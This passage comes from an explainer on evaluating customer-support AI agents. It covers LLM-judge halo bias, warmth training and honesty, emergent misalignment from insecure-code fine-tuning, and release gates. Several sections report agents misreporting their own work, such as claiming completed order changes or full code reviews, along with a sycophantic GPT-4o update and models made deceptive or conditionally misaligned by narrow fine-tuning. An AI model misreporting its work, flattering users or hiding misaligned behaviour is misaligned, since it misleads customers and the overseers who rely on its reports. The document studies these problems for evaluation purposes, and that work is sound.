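The audit also found that judges differed widely in strictness. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest judge averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient averaged 30 points above, although all 12 judges had similar correlations with those scores (0.47 to 0.56). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a team uses one model to judge tone and another to judge faithfulness, a gap between the two scores may only mean that one model is stricter. Adjusting each judge with 100 human-scored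 essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to about 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about individual essays, which no general adjustment can remove.

### Changing only the tone or only a fact

A paired-edit test avoids much of this uncertainty because the evaluators know what they changed. They first edit only the tone of a summary, which should leave its faithfulness score the same, and then change one fact, which should lower the score.

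The test needs a summary that the record fully supports. The ticket's original summary is unsuitable because it makes two unsupported claims, so a strict judge should fail it whatever else changes. An accurate version would read: "Customer wrote twice that invoice import fails above 50 MB. I rewrote the import function and raised the limit to 200 MB. I tested it with a 60 MB archive. I credited 20 dollars."

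| Version | Edit | Correct faithfulness verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, accurate | None | Pass |
| Friendly, accurate | Adds "Hi everyone!" and "Thank you for reading!" | Pass |
| Plain, false | "60 MB" becomes "180 MB" | Fail |
| Friendly, false | Both edits | Fail |

The friendly, false version is the most direct test for halo. If a judge rejects 80 of 100 plain, false summaries but only 65 of the same summaries with a greeting and thanks added, the friendly wording has led it to accept 15 more false summaries. Evaluators can run a similar test by keeping the summary the same and replacing the courteous reply to the customer with a curt one.

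Chen and colleagues summarise such tests with two numbers:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless, but each averages 0.5, so evaluators need to report S and R separately to distinguish them.

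Edits to tone can accidentally add claims. "Our patient customer wrote twice" is warmer than "Customer wrote twice", but it also adds the claim that the customer was patient. Chen and colleagues had this problem when a model lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". Human annotators judged that the padding changed how much was claimed in about two-thirds of the first 46 sentences. After a program screened out such phrases, the share fell to 11%. The annotators still disagreed too often about edits that added length, so the researchers left those edits out.

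### Which edits the judges noticed

The study's results on overstated scientific claims differed by type of edit, as the table shows. All seven judges were small or cheap models.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different layout | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal style | No | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
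| Condition deleted | Yes | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge deleted | Yes | 21.0% |

The 5.3% for style is encouraging because a change of tone seldom affected the verdict on another criterion. But the researchers chose cut-offs that favoured steady verdicts, which made a low figure likely. Formality in a scientific sentence is also quite different from courtesy to a customer.

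The judges noticed more often when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases (38.3%) than when it had been made more certain (26.2%). On the ticket, they would probably be more likely to catch "all archives now import" than a change from "the import seems to work" to "the import works". A team should include both kinds of edit in its tests, along with changed numbers, which the study didn't cover.

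Consistency was a poor guide to which judge was best. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of harmless edits but detected only 9.3% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, at 91.7%, but detected 56.1% of meaningful edits.

### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues also examined the label sets that developers use to check judges, to find out why earlier tests had not exposed this weakness. In most of these sets, each item is a pair of answers and a label for the better one. The researchers trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. These predictors could not check whether an answer was correct.

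They still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would get 50%. The figures were 54.7% for RM-Bench, 62.4% for both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and about 67% for MT-Bench. The paper describes the range as covering five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no figure for pairs.

A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's votes may have just picked the answers that looked better. Voters may also have had a real preference for certain lengths or formats. In either case, high agreement doesn't show that a judge can separate an answer's content from its presentation.

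Controlling for a single feature may not be enough. RewardBench tried to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but choosing the shorter one is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better by giving every pair of answers three levels of style. The four versions of the ticket's summary follow the same principle, because friendly wording appears equally often with true and false statements.

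### One criterion per call

Judging each quality separately is an old remedy for the halo effect. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, says that the effect lessens when raters consider everyone on one ability before moving to the next. For an LLM judge, the equivalent is to send each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge doesn't see its tone score when it scores faithfulness.

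*LLM Judges as Raters* measured how scoring each criterion in a separate call affects halo. With separate calls, the median residual correlation for six cheap judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same essays, and five of the six improved. The test was exploratory, but it is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies.

A separate call also protects against what *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. The verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria are in the prompt, even when the answer is the same. For example, adding a warmth check to the rubric might shift the faithfulness scores for the same summaries.

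Not everyone recommends separate calls. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) offers an example prompt that asks for accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness scores together, with a short reason for each. A judge can separate qualities to some extent even when it scores them together. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had judges score customer-support agents on six dimensions at once. The small model Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4-nano for using tools correctly (3.09 against 2.95 out of 5) but clearly lower for communication (2.86 against 3.51), a pattern that a single overall impression would not produce.

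Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Three LLM judges evaluated 1,021 texts, including essays, chatbot answers and dialogues, on about five criteria per text. The texts came from nine collections with human labels.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
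| The same, without one collection of learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Cost with one criterion per call | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost with the whole rubric | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Verdicts that differed between the methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric run was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Neither method was more accurate overall. Luna and Gemini did about 6 points better on the learner essays when they read the whole rubric. These were the only changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without those essays, none of the differences was clearly different from zero.

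Scoring each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, mainly because a judge has to reason about each criterion whether it scores them together or separately. With DeepSeek, the cost rose by less than a quarter, but that figure is less reliable because the companies running the model changed.

The choice of method changed verdicts more than repeating a run did. The main runs were eight days apart, so updates to the models could explain some of the difference.

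Separate calls can halve halo without improving accuracy. The two studies used different judges and texts, but the human labels may also be part of the reason. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine collections, people's ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. If some of that correlation is halo, a judge that separates the two qualities well will disagree with the labels and appear less accurate.

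For the ticket, separate calls are probably worth the extra cost. The three criteria need different evidence, and the team wants to know which one the agent failed. Combining the calls would save less than half the cost, and each score would partly reflect the other criteria.

### Errors that judges share

Separate calls do not make different judges' errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Both are much cheaper than LLM judges, and Jev was often about as accurate as them. Jev processed all nine collections for about 6 cents.

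The researchers checked how the three LLM judges had answered on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases with one criterion per call, and in 96.8% with the whole rubric. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have matched in about 50% of cases. With one criterion per call, the LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

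Some of these answers may be defensible, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in collections with several human raters per item were on items where the raters had disagreed. Still, agreement between two judges is weak evidence that both are right. Taking the middle verdict of three LLM judges never significantly beat the best single judge. People should therefore check a sample of the verdicts the judges agree on, as well as those they differ on.

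Decision models also read all the criteria in one request, and the researchers did not test whether one question affects the answer to another. A team that replaces its separate LLM calls with Jev would save money but might bring back the interference between criteria.

### Remedies without a measured effect on halo

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) asks for feedback based strictly on the given rubric, and not on the answer in general. For the ticket, a team could add, "Do not raise or lower the faithfulness score because of politeness or style." However, the paper used its instruction for all its ratings and did not compare them with ratings made without it. Judges sometimes ignore the definitions in their prompts, so they may ignore this instruction too.

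A more specific version asks the judge to classify the fault. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) examines how language models report statistical results. Its judge sees each report beside the correct interpretation and answers separately whether the conclusion is wrong and whether only the tone has shifted. On the ticket, one judge might call "the import works perfectly!" after a single 60 MB test a change of tone, while another might call it an unsupported claim, so the rubric would need an example of each. Both answers come from the same prompt, so one could still influence the other.

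Teams can also limit what each judge sees. The faithfulness judge needs the summary, the customer's messages, the test log and the billing entry, but it usually needs the agent's apology only if the summary mentions it. Limiting the tone judge is riskier, because it may need the tool results to recognise a polite but evasive answer. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, gives each dimension its own prompt and rubric, which makes it easier to give each judge different material.

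Programs avoid halo on questions simple enough for them to answer. A program that compares "180 MB" with the size of the test archive gives the same answer whether the summary is charming or rude. But programs leave a lot unchecked. In the test by Laskar and colleagues, a program checked whether agents had called the required tools, recovered from calls to unavailable ones and ended the conversation. The small model Ministral-8B passed this check in 86.8% of conversations, but the five LLM judges gave it a pass in an average of only 10.8%. The program could not check whether the agent had followed the company's policy or refused a request for a good reason.

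Combining programs with judges can also introduce a halo effect in a new way. Before the judges scored all six dimensions, Laskar and colleagues told them about any serious failure the program had found. That helps a judge assess whether the agent completed its task, but it could also lower the communication score of an agent that wrote to the customer perfectly well. On the ticket, the result of the hostile-archive test should go into the security score and stay out of the tone judge's prompt.

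## Whether the three qualities rise and fall together

Even if a judge avoids the halo effect by scoring each quality on its own evidence, the qualities may be linked. Polite agents may also tend to be careful, or training an agent to be warmer may make it less honest. In either case, a team would learn something about one quality by looking at another.

### Correlation and cause

Correlation and cause are easy to confuse. Comparing agents shows whether those with better tone also write more faithful summaries, which is correlation. Testing for cause requires changing an agent, in this case by training it for better tone and checking whether its summaries get better or worse. In this invented example, four agents get the same warmth training, and each score is out of 100.

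| Agent | Tone before | Faithfulness before | Tone after | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 95 | 90 | 90 |

Training for warmth lowers every agent's faithfulness score by five points, even though tone and faithfulness have a correlation of exactly zero both before and after the training. A team that looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that it could train for warmth without affecting the summaries.

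The two scores can also rise together from agent to agent even though training for one quality has no effect on the other, because larger models may be better at both.

### Satisfied customers whose tasks had failed

The most direct evidence on correlation is about tone and task success. In *GAUGE*, an Amazon study, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a common way of choosing between customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer and an LLM judge scores the conversation. They ran 25 agents, built on models from six companies, through about 3,700 simulated retail and airline conversations. An almost entirely automated check of the final database determined whether each task had succeeded.

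Three people also rated 150 conversations without knowing which agent they were reading or whether the task had succeeded. They saw only the messages a customer would see and scored satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, each from 1 to 7. Their ratings agreed well with one another.

Conversations that the panel found satisfying were no more likely to have succeeded than the rest. The panel rated 40 of the 150 conversations as satisfying (5 or higher), and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of all conversations. Respect, the rating closest to tone, did not predict success either. Of the conversations that scored 5 or higher for respect, 63.6% had failed, and the correlation between respect and success was −0.12, which is not clearly different from zero.

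In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a different colour and style. The agent reported that both changes were complete, and the customer left satisfied. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but one of the orders had not changed. The agent on the ticket made a similar mistake when it reported a confirmation that its customer never gave.

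### Why the panel's result is weaker than it looks

With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 71%. A bigger problem is that the conversations seem to come from a separate experiment with 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and not from the 25 agents. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of the 12, for example by cutting the agent off after six steps.

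A cut like that makes the agent fail the task but leaves its individual messages as courteous as before. The agent with six steps completed none of its tasks, yet its average satisfaction score of 4.64 was higher than those of seven of the eight working configurations. Part of the gap between satisfaction and success therefore came from the choice of sample.

Among the 25 agents, by contrast, those that were more pleasant to deal with tended to be more successful, probably because stronger models are better at both. An LLM judge played an ordinary shopper who saw only the spoken messages. In the averages that Bodhwani and colleagues publish for each agent, the shopper's satisfaction and the agent's success rate have a rank correlation of about 0.84. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, the shopper preferred the less successful one in only 10.4% of pairs.

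Ratings of single conversations were much less informative. The shopper's task had failed in 32.7% of the conversations it found satisfying, compared with 40.2% of all conversations, and across the whole scale its ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Satisfaction also depended on the customer's personality. In the experiment with crippled agents, anxious and sceptical customers had the same success rate (38%), but their average satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

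A replication with maths tutoring is hard to interpret. People gave 31 tutoring conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those (38.7%) reached a wrong answer. This is above the paper's acceptable limit of 20%, but without the error rate for all the tutoring conversations, it is unclear whether the ratings were informative.

### A judge that saw the tool calls

Another LLM judge read the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to prioritize company policy and task completion over professionalism. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, about half the overall failure rate of 40.2%.

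This 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% come from different sets of conversations, so they are not directly comparable. On what appears to be the panel's sample, 47.6% of the conversations this judge accepted had failed, compared with 57.3% overall. The judge still did better than the panel, but by a much smaller margin. It also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

The same judge ranked the 25 agents almost exactly by success (a correlation of 0.94), but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs.

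These results mean that a courteous reply to the ticket is poor evidence that the import works. Bodhwani and colleagues did not test code security or the faithfulness of summaries, so their results are not evidence about either.

### Training models to be warm

To find out whether changing a model's tone changes anything else, researchers have to train the model for tone and compare it with the original. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did this with five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbots' messages in 1,617 real conversations with people to be warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further, on the rewritten conversations.

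The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase on these ordinary questions was 7.4 points, which is lower than the abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points.

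The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 to 7.4, depending on the statistical model |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief ("I think the answer is London") | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

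Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The pattern suggests that a warm model is most likely to let a mistake stand when correcting it would feel unkind.

Three of the paper's checks support warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, apart from Llama-8B on one test, so they had not become less capable in general. They also refused harmful requests as often as before. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Asking the same two models to be warm, without any training, produced a weaker and less consistent effect.

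### Neutral training did similar damage

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued that much of the harm came from the training data rather than the warmth. The original study had no model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Casual, multi-turn conversations look very different from exam questions, so training on them might hurt exam performance whatever their tone.

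They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on it, once with the original replies (neutral) and once with warm ones. The table shows how many percentage points each model's scores rose or fell after this training. The last row shows belief honesty, which is whether a model under pressure states the same beliefs it states elsewhere.

| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen, neutral | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
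|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Medical exam | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Belief honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

In seven of the 12 comparisons, the warm version did better than the neutral one. It did worse in four, all on general knowledge or medical questions and never by more than 4 points. Comparing only the warm versions with the untrained models would have made it look as if warmth caused most of these losses.

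The researchers then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. When these examples had warm answers, the three models' scores on the first three tests changed by at most 3 points, which supports the view that unsuitable training data had caused most of the earlier damage.

### What remains of the warmth claim

The effect on honesty has been more persistent. In that second experiment, warm training lowered belief honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions trained to match their tone to the subject (direct for mathematics, firm against flattery, warm for emotional support) scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The experiment also lacked a neutral version, and in the larger experiment warm training was no worse for honesty than neutral training.

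Shi and colleagues found other drawbacks to warmth. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to treat every user like a close friend, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. A program graded these answers by exact match, so some of the drop may only reflect different wording. Accuracy did not fall when they told the model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. In a preliminary test on one model, rewarding empathy during training also weakened factual recall and honesty.

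The evidence on sad users is now mixed. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions and found that belief honesty rose in all six versions they tested, while medical reasoning got worse in five of them. A desperate tone seemed to make the models more careful about the truth but also more likely to fall back on cautious advice.

The reply also leaves one of the original results unexplained. If the conversations themselves do the damage, cold training on them should have done damage too, but it mostly didn't in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Their two cold models were much larger (32 and 70 billion parameters) and were trained on a tenth as many conversations. Cold rewriting also teaches short, direct answers, which suit exam questions and may have made up for other losses. Neither paper reports training warm, neutral and cold versions of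 the same model, the obvious way to settle this.

On balance, the claim that warmth in itself makes models get facts wrong is now weak, at least for small models. It is more plausible that indiscriminate warmth makes them less willing to say what they believe, but the evidence comes from small tests with inconsistent results. A company that wants a warmer agent should also compare it with a neutral version and test honesty separately from knowledge.

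### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A deployed model has shown the same kind of problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that each looked helpful alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and the company's usual tests had looked good. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released it.

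This case shows that training for users' approval can make a model more agreeable and less honest at the same time, and that approval ratings won't reveal the loss of honesty. It can't show that an agreeable tone by itself made the model less honest, because it wasn't an experiment and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

### Training on insecure code

The strongest evidence that training one quality can affect another comes from code security. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant writes vulnerable code without saying so. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice and deception among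 the results.

Two control groups of models didn't show the effect. One was trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. The other was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving users dangerous code that they never asked for.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

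| Test | Original GPT-4o | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Completing 240 neutral sentences harmlessly | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The model trained on insecure code still refused nearly all harmful requests, so a team that tested only refusals would have missed the change. Its truthfulness score was 12 points below the original model's. The gap with the model trained on secure code was larger, at 19.5 points, because training on secure code had raised that model's score. Secure code didn't improve the other three scores, so this gain is weak evidence that teaching an agent to write safer code would also make it more honest.

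The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. On the same eight questions, Schreiber and Goldstein classed 7.5% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

### Which models change

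Many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models, nearly all of them twice with different random seeds. An LLM judge scored how harmlessly each model completed the neutral sentences, from 0 to 10. For seven of the 12, the table shows how much lower the score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

| Model | Parameters | Drop, first run | Drop, second run |
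|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

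Only the top two showed a significant drop in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect becomes consistent only above 200 billion parameters, but other results cast doubt on this threshold. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was one of the most affected models in the original study. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code and also got harmful answers to everyday chatbot questions, averaging 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. The apparent threshold may therefore come partly from the training settings or the test questions.

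Honesty and harmlessness often fell separately. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which a model became less truthful or more harmful, but both happened in only five of them. A team that checked for only one of these changes could miss the other.

The side effects also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven cases of emergent misalignment, the researchers could stop training after the model had learned at least 90% of the insecure coding but before it became more harmful elsewhere. So even in affected models, writing vulnerable code and giving harmful answers are partly separable.

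A model that passes standard tests may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that told them to be malicious. Training with such a prompt is a known way to reduce misalignment when the prompt is later removed. But a 2025 study had found that models trained this way misbehaved when a system prompt told them that they write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* reports misbehaviour under various system prompts, all but one of which mentioned neither insecure code nor malice. These harmless prompts did not have the same effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tests of an agent's honesty should therefore use the system prompts and kinds of task it will meet in practice, including coding.

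### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. One explanation is that the model learns to be bad in general. According to *Follow the Gradient*, some researchers have found that models trained on different harmful data end up with a similar internal representation of misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better than one limited to the task. A related explanation is that the model takes on an evil persona.

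Li and colleagues think the effect is ordinary generalisation, in which training changes a model most on questions that resemble the training examples. They measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the original model. In 12 combinations of models and data, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

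There is good evidence against a single internal direction for misalignment. The direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code was unrelated to the one from the same model trained on bad medical advice. If both shared one cause, removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model should have made it safer, but its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Models trained on similar kinds of advice did share a direction.

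Part of the effect may also come from incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut the effect by about half on average.

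If bad training data gives a model a generally bad character, everything written by an agent like the one on the ticket is suspect, including its apology to the customer. If the damage stays near the training examples, it is more likely to appear in the agent's other coding work, and perhaps in its reports about its code. The results on distance favour the second explanation, but none of these experiments examined such reports.

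The experiments also don't show that an agent that writes vulnerable code is dishonest. The researchers trained models on thousands of examples chosen for their vulnerabilities, but the agent working on the ticket left out one path check, probably because nothing in the job prompted it to consider a malicious archive.

### Pairings that these studies leave untested

No experiment in this section scored the same agents for all three of tone, introduced vulnerabilities and faithful summaries. For each pair of qualities, the closest experiments measured something else in place of at least one of them.

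| Pair | Closest evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and faithful summaries | Warmth training and belief honesty | Nobody compared a summary with its source |
| Tone and code security | Warmth training and a coding test | The test checked only whether the code worked |
| Code security and faithful summaries | Insecure-code training and truthfulness | The questions were about general knowledge and deception |

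In the coding test that Shi and colleagues included, models trained to be warm did no worse than those given neutral training. The warm versions solved 47%, 63% and 66% of the problems, and the neutral ones solved 44%, 63% and 61%. These figures do not measure the security of the code.

Researchers could fill the gap with existing methods. To test how tone affects the other two qualities, they could have warm, neutral and cold versions of one model write code for tasks with hidden attacks and summarize cases, then check the summaries claim by claim. They could also train the same model on secure or insecure code and score its summaries, which would test the link between code security and faithfulness.

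Measuring correlation would require scores on all three criteria for many agents, and results from separate benchmarks are a poor substitute. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the two highest functional-and-secure rates on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, yet both falsely claimed a complete review in more than a third of the runs by Smyth and colleagues. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but their results show that an agent can lead on code security and still misreport its own work.

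## Combining the scores into a release decision

Since a good score on one criterion is weak evidence of good scores on the others, a team has to consider all three before it releases an agent. It can average the scores, set a minimum for each, or combine the two methods. In this invented example, the winning agent depends on the method.

Two agents each work through 100 test tickets. The tone score is the share of replies that pass every tone check. The secure-code score is the functional-and-secure rate, and the faithfulness score is the share of summaries with no unsupported claim.

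| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Secure code | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.717 |

A wins on average score, although three-quarters of its code is broken or vulnerable. A gate is a minimum score that an agent must reach regardless of its other scores. A gate of 0.5 on secure code eliminates A, so B wins.

### Three rules for the same scores

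The table shows how the two agents do under each of the three rules Anthropic mentions. The pass marks are 0.8 for tone and faithfulness and 0.5 for secure code.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.723 | 0.717 | A |
| Every criterion must pass | Fails on secure code | Fails on tone | Neither |
| Gates on secure code and faithfulness, then the average | Fails on secure code | Passes with 0.717 | B |

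With equal weights, a failure on any criterion counts the same. Over 100 tickets, A writes 25 more courteous replies than B and 12 more faithful summaries, but 35 fewer pieces of working, secure code. A has the higher average because it gains 37 successes and loses 35. A team that uses equal weights is accepting a trade that few companies would knowingly make.

Adjusting the weights helps only a little. If secure code counts for 35% of the total and the other two criteria share the rest, B moves ahead by 0.002. But an agent with perfect scores for tone and faithfulness would still beat B even if it scored only 0.20 for secure code. The gap between A and B is also too small to rely on. In GAUGE, a judge preferred the worse of two near-equal agents in 31% of pairs.

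Averages work well for failures that are minor and easy to undo. A colleague can follow a curt reply with a kinder one, and a good apology can make up for a slightly technical explanation. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Averages are also useful during development, because a team can see its secure-code score rise from 0.25 to 0.45, while a gate at 0.5 would record both scores as failures.

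The argument for a gate on secure code is that courtesy can't undo the damage if an attacker overwrites the accounting service's program. The hybrid suits the ticket best because it blocks an agent for dangerous code or false summaries but lets tone affect the ranking.

### Setting a gate

A pass mark makes sense only for a particular test. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, a pass mark of 50% would have rejected every agent, including GPT-5.6 Sol with the security reminder (46.2%). On everyday tickets that rarely involve danger, the same pass mark could let through a careless agent.

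Scores near a gate also depend on luck. An agent whose true success rate on such tasks is 55% would score below 0.5 on about 13% of 100-task tests. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for approving agents for business use, which requires the score's lower confidence bound, not just the score, to be above the target. At 95% confidence, B's score of 0.60 would clear the gate if it came from 100 tasks (a lower bound of 0.51) but not from 40 (0.46).

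Their procedure also requires new test cases whenever a team changes its set-up after seeing the results. Suppose a team tests five versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 45%. If the results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version scores at least 50% on 100 tasks. That version would have about an 18% chance of doing so again on 100 new tasks.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. With three bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 15%. Using 98.3% confidence for each lowers that maximum to 5%. A team needs this correction if it publishes the bounds as a set. The release rule needs it less because, even without it, an agent that falls short on one criterion has at most a 5% chance of clearing that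 gate, however well it does on the others.

Separate scores also don't measure how often an agent gets everything right on the same ticket. For B, that share could be from 15% to 60%, depending on whether its failures fall on the same tickets. For A, it is between 17% and 25%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore judge success case by case. A team can restrict success to cases that meet every required condition and keep the separate scores for diagnosis.

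### Releasing an agent with human review

A team can also release an agent on condition that people check some of its work. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a cut-off went to a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review (72.8% and 72.5%). But to qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, so Sonnet 5 would take up less of the reviewers' time.

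These results depend on how well the reviewers perform. If nobody has measured the reviewers' success rate, the method allows a team to assume one, but the approval is then valid only if that assumption is correct. For the ticket, the company could send replies automatically but have an engineer approve every change to code that handles uploads. An agent's confidence would not reliably show which changes need review, since agents often don't notice that their code is vulnerable.

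### A gate that ignored the quality scores

A gate is useful only if the scores can trigger it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 simulated conversations, its automatic gate reported no failures, but human review found 23 distinct defects.

The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the LLM judge's scores for understanding the request, brand voice or personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes caused a failure.

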